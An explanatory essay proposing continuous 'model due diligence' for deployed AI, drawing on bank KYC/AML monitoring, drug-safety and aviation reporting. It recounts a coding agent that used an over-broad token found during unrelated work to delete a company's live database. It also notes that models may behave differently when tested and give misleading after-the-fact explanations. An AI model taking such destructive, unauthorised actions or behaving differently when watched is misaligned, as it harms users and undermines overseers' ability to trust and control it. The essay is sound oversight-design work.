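# Continuous Due Diligence on Deployed AI Models: What Know-Your-Customer and Anti-Money-Laundering Rules Teach

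## How banks watch their customers, and the same idea applied to AI models

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who each customer is and what activity to expect from them. They are part of a wider anti-money-laundering (AML) regime, which comprises the laws, bank programmes and public authorities intended to detect and deter the movement of criminal money. After the account opens, bank staff must keep comparing what the customer does with what the customer said they would do, look harder where the risk is greater, and tell the authorities when something looks like crime. Customer due diligence consists of identifying a customer, understanding their business, grading their risk and keeping that information current. Enhanced due diligence means deeper checks on customers with a high risk grade.

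Model due diligence would apply to AI models the same kind of scrutiny that banks have applied to customers for half a century. After a company deploys a model, people would keep watching what it does, and watch more closely where more could go wrong. This is a proposal assembled from existing parts, and no complete regime of this kind appears to exist.

### Who writes the rules

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes recommendations and grades countries on how well they follow them. FATF has no power over banks. Governments turn its recommendations into law, and national supervisors inspect banks against that law. Rich countries can also do badly in FATF's judgment. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that FATF and two other international bodies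 had found the United States falling short on money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing (paying for weapons of mass destruction).

FATF's *Recommendation 10*, as published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, requires a bank to understand the purpose of its relationship with a customer and, if the customer is a company, who owns and controls it. For as long as the relationship lasts, the bank must also check that transactions fit what it knows of the customer, their business and their risk. It must apply all these measures even to customers it considers safe, but it can decide how far to take each one according to risk.

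In the United States, FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, sets the detailed rules. It is also the country's financial intelligence unit, which receives and analyses banks' reports of suspicious activity. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a new rule that would require AML programmes to have four pillars. The first covers risk assessment, internal controls and ongoing customer due diligence; the others are independent testing, a compliance officer and staff training. Ongoing due diligence would mean drawing up customer risk profiles and monitoring transactions to identify and report suspicious ones, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN issues proposed rule revising the AML program requirements for financial institutions*. The European Union is replacing 27 sets of national rules with one directly applicable regulation and a European supervisor, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). The new regime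 takes effect on 10 July 2027, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026).

### One customer, from opening to closure

Take an invented customer, a florist in Ohio who has formed a company and wants a business account.

To identify the customer, branch staff collect the company's registration papers and tax number, check the owner's identity document, and ask who else owns or controls the company. Then they ask about the business. The florist expects sales of about $40,000 a month, mostly by card, with perhaps $6,000 in cash, and regular payments to two wholesalers, one of them in the Netherlands. The bank records these answers as the account's expected activity, and all its later monitoring depends on them.

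The bank then gives the customer a risk grade. Software usually calculates it from the customer's answers, and compliance staff can overrule it. A local shop with one owner and modest cash takings would get a low grade. If the owner were a foreign politician, or owned the shop through three offshore companies, the grade would be high and the bank would ask for things like proof of where the money came from.

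Monitoring software compares the account's transactions with its expected activity and with known laundering patterns. For fourteen months nothing stands out. Then the cash deposits climb to $45,000 a month, in sums of about $9,000. A US bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) for cash deposits above $10,000, whether or not it suspects anything, and these sums are a little below that threshold. Most of the money leaves within two days for a company in a country where the florist has no supplier.

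The software raises an alert, which is only an automatic flag that something may be wrong. This one could have many innocent explanations, such as a second shop or a run of weddings. An analyst in the compliance department reviews it first and would close it if, say, the same jump had happened every May. It hadn't, so an investigator pulls the account history, searches public records and has the branch ask the florist about the change. The florist mentions a market stall but cannot produce a lease or any invoices.

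The investigator writes up the case, and the bank's compliance officer decides whether to report it. The bank needs only to suspect a crime, not prove one. If the officer decides to report it, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, under strict deadlines and secrecy rules. FinCEN receives reports from banks all over the country, so an analyst there can link the florist's deposits to those of a nail salon that banks elsewhere and has been paying the same foreign company. The florist's own bank would struggle to make that link. Police and prosecutors can also search the reports, and they decide whether to open a criminal case. The bank may never learn the outcome.

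The bank does decide whether to keep the customer. It could watch the account more closely or restrict it for a while, but in this case it closes the account.

A national bank's supervisor is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Its examiners check whether the bank's files are complete, whether somebody dealt with the alerts, and whether the reports went out on time. They do not rule on whether the florist launders money. So information about a suspicious customer goes to the financial intelligence unit and the police, while information about the bank's own diligence goes to the supervisor, which may know nothing about how useful the reports were.

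### Periodic, triggered and continuous review

The Swedish financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, divides the follow-up on a customer into two jobs. The first is to check transactions against expectations, as the software did with the florist. The second is to check that the information behind those expectations is still sufficient and up to date, and that the risk grade is still right. The second job is easy to neglect, but the first depends on it. If the florist had opened another shop and nobody had updated the file, the software would flag legitimate takings every month.

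The traditional method is periodic review. Deloitte's *The continuous Know Your Customer (KYC) journey* (2024) gives the typical interval as one, three or five years, depending on the customer's risk rating, though in practice it ranges from six months for some very high-risk customers to more than five years for low-risk consumers. The European Union's *Article 26 Ongoing monitoring of the business relationship* (2024) will limit the gap between updates to one year for higher-risk customers and five years for all others. Even within these limits, a review can come long after a customer's behavior changes. If the florist had been rated low-risk at opening and reviewed every five years, the first review would have come more than three and a half years after the large inflows of cash began, a change that transaction monitoring caught.

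Article 26 requires banks to review customers after trigger events as well as at fixed intervals. A trigger event occurs whenever the customer's circumstances change or the bank learns a relevant fact about them. CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* lists the main kinds of possible triggers in AMLA's draft guidelines of June 2026: changes in identity, ownership or legal status; odd behaviour or transactions; bad press; a customer's move into public office; and changes in finances or line of business. AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026 (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*). A bank can respond to a trigger only if it learns of it. If the florist quietly sells half the company to a cousin, for example, the bank needs some way to find out.

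Continuous KYC, also called perpetual KYC, tries to fix that with automation. Software collects data from company registers, news, watchlists and the bank's own records, and updates the customer's risk rating as the data arrives. Staff review what has changed instead of the whole file. In effect, this is triggered review with a much longer list of triggers, which software detects. It can replace some or all of the scheduled refresh where the law allows.

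Deloitte, which advises banks on such projects, acknowledges several difficulties. Some customers, such as rich individuals with private investment companies, leave little public data to monitor. Old computer systems are hard to connect, and the change is expensive. Examiners are also used to picking out refreshed files and reading them, so a bank that no longer produces such files has to show in some other way, such as through audit logs, that it is managing the risk. The paper's most useful observation is that most institutions keep KYC and transaction monitoring apart. The monitoring models therefore do not use what the KYC staff have learned about a customer's new products or expected activity, and they produce faulty alerts.

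Deloitte expected wide adoption to take several more years. Regulators may now be pushing in the same direction. In September 2026, FinCEN was preparing a new customer due diligence rule, according to *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026). By late November, Díaz Santos (2026) was arguing in *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot* that FinCEN's proposal and AMLA's standards both make due diligence continuous. That article comes from ThetaRay, which sells monitoring software, so its claim deserves some skepticism. Under the European rules, at least, banks will have to respond to events and still meet the one-year and five-year limits.

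### Model due diligence

Model due diligence means continually checking a deployed AI model's behaviour against a written record of what the model is supposed to do, with closer scrutiny where the risk is higher. It applies to a deployment, meaning a particular model version together with its instructions, tools, permissions and users. The same model can power a homework helper and an agent that moves money, but these are separate deployments with different risks. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that uses it in a product or organisation. One company may be both, and either might monitor the deployment.

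A hypothetical online shoe shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' messages. The agent can look up orders and refund up to $150 without approval. Its behaviour profile, the counterpart of the florist's expected activity, might record that it refunds about 4% of the orders it handles, opens only the records of customers who have written in, never asks for card numbers, and passes legal threats to a human.

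| Step | The florist's bank | The shoe shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Branch staff check who the florist is and who owns the company | The deployer records the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and users |
| Expected activity | Staff write down likely turnover, cash, suppliers and countries | Staff write a behaviour profile: tasks, limits, normal rates, and things that should never happen |
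| Risk grade | Low; a high grade would bring enhanced due diligence | A risk tier decides how much scrutiny the deployment gets |
| Monitoring | Software compares payments with the profile | Software, other AI models or staff compare the agent's messages and actions with the profile |
| Alert | Cash deposits jump to $45,000 a month | Refunds jump from 4% to 15% of orders |
| Investigation | Compliance staff look for an innocent explanation | Staff read the logs, try to reproduce the behaviour and look for its cause |
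| Report | The bank files a SAR with FinCEN, and police can search it | The deployer or developer reports serious cases to a public authority that can compare them across companies |
| Restriction or closure | The bank limits or closes the account | The company narrows the agent's permissions, returns to an earlier version, or withdraws it |
| Review | Every one to five years, on trigger events, or continuously | On a schedule, and after trigger events such as a new model version or a new tool |
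| Supervision | OCC examiners inspect the bank's programme | An outside body inspects the company's programme |

The behaviour profile matters most here. A company that logs every word its agent writes is still not doing due diligence if nobody has written down what the agent should be doing. A refund rate of 15%, for example, means little on its own, because it might be normal for shoes. The grading matters as well, because a company that watches its homework helper as closely as its payments agent will probably watch neither very well. The table does not show whether a model resembles a bank customer closely enough for all this to carry over.

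### Other checks with similar names

AI companies sometimes check the identity of the people who use their models, asking for a passport or a company registration before granting access to something powerful. This is KYC in the ordinary sense, which looks for suspicious customers. Model due diligence checks the model's conduct, which can go wrong even when the user is trustworthy. A user with a verified passport may still have an agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. Someone investigating an alert may need both kinds of check, because a problem with the user and a problem with the model can produce the same alert. The jump in refunds at the shoe shop could come from a fraudster who has found wording that tricks the agent, or from an update that left the agent misreading the returns policy. Blocking a customer would help only in the first case.

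Egan and Heim (2023) also applied the banking term to the sale of computing power, or compute, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to make cloud companies identify customers who rent enough compute to train the most capable models. They were responding to a gap in export controls. The US had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on such rentals, partly because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip after export.

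Their scheme had four parts:

- a threshold, in total computing operations, above which the checks would apply, with regular reassessment as training grew more efficient;
- duties on cloud companies to gather information, detect fraud, keep records and report customers who matched a government list of high-risk profiles;
- staff and expertise in the US Commerce Department to run the scheme;
- agreement with other countries on similar rules.

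The threshold was practical because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into operations. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a partly similar rule, which would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The rule was still not final a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting provisions. The customer in Egan and Heim's scheme is a company building a model. Their paper excludes large-scale deployment, which is where model due diligence starts.

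Tests before release resemble the questions at the bank branch, and a deployer should not write a behaviour profile without them. But the florist would have passed any check the bank ran in the first year. Similarly, a developer cannot test the shoe shop's agent before the model is released, because the shop has not yet given it instructions, tools or customers.

The closest parallel to due diligence on AI models is the guidance that bank supervisors give on validating statistical models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The main American text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both it and a 2021 statement on the models that banks use in their own AML systems on 17 April 2026. The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern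 models, including those they buy from vendors. Like model due diligence, it calls for banks to keep checking a model's results after they start using it. But OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, whereas some AI models can also act, for example by issuing a refund or opening somebody's records. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing fast, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance.

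The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026, when it gave bank examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The OCC now uses that term, following an executive order, for what most people call AI. The framework mainly addresses generative and agentic systems and covers much of the table above. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for, who may use it, what data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a human should review or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after any material change. It may also classify each use by the consequences of failure, monitor for rare harmful events as well as average performance, and rehearse how it would contain or suspend a system that went wrong. State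 regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and Pape (2026) reported in September, in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, that their umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

The OCC framework sets no requirements for banks, and it applies only to AI that banks use. It has no equivalent of the suspicious activity report. Under the framework, a bank reports serious incidents to its own management, and tells anyone outside the bank only if a law or contract requires it.

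## Whether a deployed model is enough like a bank customer

An argument from analogy cites similarities that people already accept between two things in support of some further similarity. Its conclusion does not usually follow with certainty, and the support can be strong or weak, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Bank customers and deployed AI models both do a great many small things, most of them harmless, through companies that keep records. The further claim is that the scrutiny banks apply to customers would also work on models. It needs five premises, all of them at least roughly true of banking:

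1. An intermediary sees the activity.
2. The intermediary has reason to look honestly.
3. Harm leaves traces in the record.
4. An outside authority can act on what the intermediary tells it.
5. Regulators can contain evasion.

The idea may still work if one of its premises fails for AI, but somebody has to redesign the part of the system that depends on that premise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and power, similarly argues that it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI.

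### Ansari's three analogues

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and looks for existing regimes to learn from. Ansari thinks arms control suits the oversight of chips and data centres, where a few large facilities produce a few valuable things. Models in use, by contrast, generate huge numbers of small transactions spread over many companies and users. Ansari therefore turns to finance, medicines and aviation, and calls financial monitoring "structurally the closest analogue" of the three.

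| Regime | What it examines | Who monitors | Lessons for AI | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transaction monitoring | Each transaction | Regulated intermediaries, such as banks | Identity checks work at scale; authorities can adjust reporting thresholds; only international coordination contains evasion | National regulation; rules for cloud platforms and marketplaces |
| Drug-safety surveillance | The product as people actually use it | A regulator that collects reports of harm | Surveillance after release suits the monitoring of capabilities; a regulator-run system helps when deployers are uncooperative; the system must find rare, severe cases among many minor ones | International monitoring of capabilities |
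| Aviation safety reporting | Each flight and incident | Independent investigators | Reporting must be separate from liability; operators, regulators and investigators must be separate bodies; every failure is a chance to learn | Incident reporting of any kind |

The lesson about identity checks is based on the scale of the banking regime, in which banks check customers across more than 200 jurisdictions and which took thirty years to build. The lesson about thresholds is weaker than it looks, because the American threshold for reporting cash has stood at $10,000 since the 1970s, although Ansari says that authorities recalibrate thresholds over time. Ansari credits bodies such as FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of financial intelligence units, with the regime's survival despite evasion, and expects AI monitoring to face the same evasion with no equivalent response.

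This verdict only partly supports due diligence on models, because the customer in Ansari's discussion of know-your-customer checks is the person or company sending requests, not the model. The comparison supports the general arrangement, in which a few intermediaries watch many transactions, but it does little to show whether it makes sense to treat a model as a suspect.

### What each company can see

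A bank sees a payment because it carries the payment out, but the florist's bank still had to send someone to ask why $9,000 had arrived in cash. A company that runs a model on its own servers sees more, since it receives every request and generates every reply. Ansari found that the technology behind fifteen of the twenty mechanisms was already in commercial use at one or more of four major providers. This technology includes tools for counting usage, tying requests to accounts and suspending a model. Commercial use is a modest standard, as Ansari says, and does not make a tool good enough for a regulator.

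Different companies see different parts of a deployed model's activity. The developer of the shoe shop's agent may have the messages but doesn't know what refund rate is normal for shoes. The shop knows its refund rate but can't tell whether other shops have the same problem. Banks also see only part of their customers' activity, which is one reason for having a financial intelligence unit. The divided view is therefore a reason to send reports to a common recipient, and I would not count it against the analogy.

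Privacy is a harder objection. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and finds it unsettled whether privacy law permits sufficiently detailed monitoring. People tell chatbots things they would never write on a bank transfer. A company could reduce the intrusion by monitoring actions, such as refunds issued and records opened, and reading conversations only after an alert. That would work fairly well for agents, but would leave little to monitor in a chatbot that only talks.

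### Watching a product you made and sell

A developer built the model it monitors and earns money from it. Banks also earn money from their customers, but a bank with a million customers hardly notices losing one, while a developer may get most of its revenue from two or three models. A bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) accuses somebody else, but a developer that reports a fault in its model admits to a defect in its own product, and a claimant's lawyer may later ask for the report. The law protects banks from lawsuits over SARs and punishes them for failing to file, whereas a developer will often be safer staying silent about ordinary faults in its model.

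An outside assessor is not necessarily independent. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe early, nominally external audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems throughout their lives, warns that evaluators who depend on a deploying company's money share its conflicts of interest. The remedies Ziosi and colleagues list include pooled funding, auditors assigned in rotation by a regulator, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

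Most of the mechanisms that Ansari rates for readiness do not address a developer that hides what it knows. The paper rates each mechanism against dishonest developers, deployers, users and people who retrain the model, at three levels of capability, which gives sixty ratings for each group. For developers, 45 of the sixty are "not applicable", because the mechanisms operate only after the developer has finished its work.

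The best reply is that the developer doesn't have to be the only one watching. The shoe shop did not build the model, can switch to another, and loses money when its agent pays out too many refunds. Cloud platforms can watch as well. According to Ansari, Google's Vertex platform runs its own check for suspected child abuse images on the Anthropic models it hosts, and keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain powerful models, whatever the maker's retention policy. Anthropic cannot turn that off. But these watchers help most when a fault costs them money. If a companion chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it, the developer, the deployer and the platform may all earn more, and a report would have to come from a user, a relative or a doctor.

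### Harm that leaves no record

Anyone who launders money through a bank has to move it through an account, so the crime produces entries in the bank's books. Some AI harms also leave records, such as the time and amount of an improper refund or the time a file was deleted. Bad medical advice is different, because the log contains the advice but not what the patient did next.

*The Watchtower Imperative* lists dependency, the replacement of human company and the loss of skills among the slow harms that only continuous monitoring could pick up. Averages can hide these harms. In the paper's example, longer sessions may be a healthy sign in adults but a sign of unhealthy attachment in adolescents. The paper proposes keeping separate baselines for users at different stages of development, which would require the company to know roughly how old its users are.

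Few companies track outcomes, even where outcomes matter a great deal. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They want monitors to run separate statistical tests for whether the incoming data has changed and whether the tool's performance has fallen. Testing performance usually requires somebody to find out the right answer for a sample of patients, so they favour methods that need few confirmed answers.

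In defence of the analogy, banks rarely see the underlying crime either. The florist's bank saw cash and a foreign transfer, but not what had produced the cash. Monitoring needs only a measurable change that accompanies the harm often enough. Records of real use can also reveal behaviour that tests miss, since some models behave differently when tested. But a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour because, as Ansari notes, it can look legitimate without reflecting the computation behind the answer.

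### An authority that can do something

A SAR can start an investigation that ends with police arresting a launderer. For AI, it is often unclear who would receive a report, let alone act on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identified 55 enforceable provisions in the guidance and other soft law it studied, and 15 of them came from four financial-sector documents. This is because financial regulators already have power over the firms, the law already recognises the harms, and there is a working route for reporting serious incidents, with a named recipient and a deadline. Only two documents in the dataset set out a complete reporting chain, one of them from the body that governs Brazil's courts. This premise therefore holds best where AI enters a sector that already has a strong regulator, and less well in a sector without one, such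 as shoe retail.

A developer's remedies are in some ways better than a bank's. A customer whose account is closed can open one at another bank, whereas a developer can retrain a model and the correction may reach every copy. The threat of prison deters some launderers and cannot deter a model, but penalties can still influence the company that trains or deploys it.

Because copies of a model share faults, pooling records from many deployments can also make those faults easier to detect. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks. A shop whose agent handles 300 tasks a day will see it about once a year and probably put it down to bad luck, while a developer whose model handles 20 million tasks a day will see it about 200 times a day. Bank customers do not share faults in this way, so pooling records should help developers more than it helps banks. However, deployments differ in their tools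 and instructions, and a fault may appear in only some of them.

Problems are also harder to act on when many deployers share a model. If the OCC's examiners found a bank too slow to close suspicious accounts, the bank could close them one at a time. Withdrawing a model would cut off every homework helper, payments agent and shoe shop that relies on it, including the great majority that had no problem. Retraining the model avoids this but may change other behaviour, so each deployer would need to check that its behaviour profile still fits the new version.

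### Evasion and open weights

In banking, the customer does most of the evading, whereas with models, a user can trick the model, a deployer can switch off its controls, and someone with access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Ansari concludes that the available mechanisms are ready only where the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Of the 60 ratings for dishonest deployers, 11 are adequate, 20 partial and 29 inadequate. Nine of the 11 adequate ones concern the least capable deployers. No mechanism is adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, and only three offer partial protection.

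These numbers are one researcher's judgments. A second rater checked the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, which is reassuring, but did not check how the mechanisms were rated against each adversary. The general result is still hard to dispute, because most of the mechanisms run on a platform and no longer apply to a deployer who leaves it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, so that no outside provider receives the requests. Ansari finds no shared means of monitoring such use, and expects this gap in monitoring to grow as open-weight models approach the abilities of the best closed ones. The suggested fallback is to control the chips that the models run on. This problem goes beyond ordinary evasion because, without an intermediary, even an honest and careful user of an open-weight model is outside the system.

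The best defence of the analogy is a comparison with cash. Banks cannot see banknotes change hands, but criminals with a lot of cash usually want to deposit some of it, and banks can check them then. Similarly, an agent running on a laptop needs other people's services to do many kinds of damage. A payment company can see it send money, and a cloud host can see it delete a server. But these companies may not know that a model is responsible, and they never see some harms, such as abusive images that a person generates and keeps at home. Strict monitoring of hosted models could also drive the worst users towards open ones. I think this premise is the weakest of the five, and international coordination would only partly help, since open models' weights are already on people's hard drives.

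### The case for medicines and aviation

Banks monitor transactions to find bad customers, while drug-safety and aviation investigators look for faults in a product or procedure. Looking for faults may be a more natural way to think about monitoring a model.

A drug is a known product that millions of people take, but trials before release are too small to reveal its rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one case. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers after release, in databases such as the FDA's, long known as FAERS. Analysts then look for harms that are reported unusually often with one drug. Suppose the same method were used for coding agents, and 5% of the reports about one agent involved deleted data, compared with 1% of the reports about all others. That fivefold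 difference would justify an investigation, but it would not prove that the agent was at fault. It also would not show how often deletions happen, because nobody has counted the tasks that went well.

Drug safety reporting handles the maker's conflict of interest better than banking does. Drug companies, like AI developers, make and sell what they report on, but a doctor can report directly to the regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a similar arrangement in AI, with reports from users as well as developers, partly to reduce the gap between what companies know and what the government knows. The arrangement may not transfer easily, because medicine has trained people between the product and the patient who know what harm looks like. Medicine also has more agreement about what to measure, and a drug's molecule stays the same while reports accumulate. *The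 AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that the aims of an AI evaluation are more contested than a clinical endpoint, and that AI capabilities change quickly.

Existing AI databases do not solve this. Two of the main ones rely on voluntary reports and use different definitions, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues add that such collections may contain the most publicized events rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

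Aviation's strength is that it protects people who report mistakes. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes how the US Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots and air traffic controllers report their mistakes and near misses without fear of discipline, except for gross negligence. NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator, so the reports go to a body that cannot take away anyone's licence. In Europe, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes prevention, not blame, the sole purpose of such reporting and leaves accident investigation to separate national authorities. Ansari thinks this separation is essential because, without it, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

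A no-blame promise like this would probably do more than a duty to report suspicion to encourage an engineer who notices something odd about a model to report it. But a pilot who reports a near miss was on the plane and has a strong reason to want the problem fixed. An AI company may save money by leaving a problem alone, and a no-blame rule that covered the company as well as its staff could protect that choice. Aviation also has so few accidents that investigators can spend months on each one.

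### A deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). The outage lasted more than 30 hours and cut rental companies off from their bookings and customer records.

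*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. During unrelated work, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a deletion command. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the job required. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours, but its programming interface deleted the database immediately. The backups also appeared to be lost, but Railway later recovered all the data.

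Under a bank-style system, PocketOS would have written a behaviour profile allowing the agent to edit code but never to delete stored data. The deletion would obviously breach that profile, but the alert would arrive after the database had gone, whereas the florist's pattern took weeks to build up. A closer banking precedent is sanctions screening, where software holds a payment until it has checked the names against a list. After the deletion, PocketOS would restrict the agent's permissions and report the case to an authority, which could look for similar ones. Two candidates are the incidents reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. They might share a model or a tool with the PocketOS case, or only a bad result. Windows junctions,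 a kind of link between folders, were not part of Railway's account of the PocketOS case.

A drug-safety system would add the deletion to a database and wait for more cases, because one case is weak evidence of how risky the agent is. Counting cases is reliable only if the entries are accurate. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, logged this deletion. The AI-generated entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), sensibly classes it as an incident because harm had occurred. But it reports significant data loss without mentioning the recovery, and it lists real estate among the affected industries, so an analyst searching for incidents in car rental could easily miss it.

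Aviation-style investigators would learn the most from this single case. They would collect the logs from PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, and ask why the token had such wide access and why two routes to the same deletion had different safeguards. Farrant quotes the agent's written apology, which lists the safety rules the agent had broken, but investigators would not rely on it because a model can generate a plausible explanation after the event without identifying the cause. They also would not have to rely on Railway, which has a reputation to protect and tells customers that an agent cannot "go rogue" through its newer connection for AI tools.

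However, Railway also found faults of its own. It now delays deletions through its programming interface by 48 hours, delays the deletion of backups too, and plans to make the choice of token clearer. None of these changes involved the model. Anyone monitoring only Claude Opus 4.6 would have missed the token and the lack of a delay.

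## Identity: which model is being watched, and when it has changed

As the PocketOS case showed, a due-diligence file needs to record more than the model's name. The florist's bank can identify its customer more easily, because the florist remains the same person when the shop gets a new till. With a model, someone has to define what counts as the same model before anyone can tell that it has changed.

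In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four kinds of identity that people tend to confuse. A model is the trained artifact, which stays the same until someone retrains it. An agent is a model with particular instructions, tools and a persona. A workload is one running copy, and there may be thousands at once. Delegated authority is what a person or company has allowed the agent to do on their behalf. A deployment includes the model, the agent's set-up and its authority. Which copy did what matters mostly to investigators afterwards.

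*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a version tag, or a hash of the model's weights (a short code computed from the file), as a partial identifier, since every agent built on the same release shares it. A matching hash is good evidence that nobody has altered the weights. But behaviour can change while the weights stay the same:

- Someone can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. In 2025 this happened three times to the version of the chatbot Grok on X, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues recount in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Its developer, xAI, blamed employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the other.
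- A tool or permission can turn a harmless mistake into a costly one. If the shoe shop raises the refund limit from $150 to $1,500, the same misreading of the returns policy can cost ten times as much.
- An agent with memory may treat a customer differently because of a note it stored last month, which may be wrong.
- Routing software may send easy messages to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Changing the rule changes which model answers, though the product's name stays the same.

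Fine-tuning, which is further training on a client's own examples, changes a model's weights, but the client may keep using the original model's name.

### An identity file and a behaviour profile

An identity file records what the deployment consists of, so that a later reader can tell whether it is still the same one. This is what the shoe shop's might contain:

| Field | Entry for the shoe shop's agent |
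|---|---|
| Purpose and users | Answers messages about orders; open to the public |
| Responsible parties | The developer, the cloud host, the software firm that sold the agent, and a named manager at the shop |
| Model | Exact version and release date; automatic updates off |
| Other models | A cheaper model answers questions about opening hours; the log shows which model replied |
| Fine-tuning | None |
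| Instructions | Version 14, with full text and date |
| Tools and permissions | Looks up orders; refunds up to $150; every access token within reach, and what each one opens |
| Memory and documents | Keeps notes on a customer for 30 days; reads the returns policy of 1 October |
| Hosting | The host's filters, settings and period for keeping logs |
| Notice of changes | The host promises 30 days' warning of a new model version, but none for new filters |
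| Last check | When somebody last tested the live service against this file |

The entry on tokens is there because of PocketOS. Some of the other entries can come from the developer's model card, which describes a model's training, intended use and test results. But as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a model card doesn't prove that the model in use is the one it describes.

The behaviour profile can be short. For the same agent it might read:

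> The agent handles about 300 orders a day, mostly answering questions about late parcels, sizes and returns. It refunds about 4% of them, with a normal weekly range of 3% to 5%. It opens only the records of customers who have written in. It passes on to staff any legal threats or reports of injury. It never asks for a card number or promises a refund above $150. When a customer has the returns policy wrong, it says so politely, even if the customer is angry. Returns should rise in January.

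The weekly range allows for chance, which at this volume would move the observed rate nearly a percentage point either way from a true rate of 4%. The sentence about angry customers is much harder to check than the refund rate, so a busy shop might well leave it out.

### Which changes should trigger a review

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put some of the right questions to the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They asked which details are essential to an agent's identity, whether those details should be fixed or vary with the task, and how permissions should adapt when an agent gains new tools.

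Under a simple rule, any change to the identity file would be a trigger event, and the size of the review would depend on the change. After a small edit to the instructions, staff could rerun a few hundred saved customer messages and compare the replies with the profile. After a new model version, a wider permission or a new group of users, someone would have to reconsider the profile itself. Without this distinction, the shop would either review its agent every week or stop recording small changes.

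The rule works well for a new tool. Suppose the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses. The model and the refund limit stay the same, but a thief could now talk the agent into redirecting a parcel. The old profile doesn't cover address changes, so monitoring against it would raise no alert. The shop therefore has to revise the profile before it switches the tool on.

Fine-tuning by a client is harder to handle. If the shop trains the model on old chats in which staff were generous, the agent may start giving refunds that the policy forbids. Fine-tuning can also disable a model's safety training, according to research that Ansari cites, so the developer's test results may no longer apply. The safest course is to open a new identity file for the fine-tuned model and name the original in it. If the developer later finds a fault in the original, the shop will know to check the fine-tuned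 model for it.

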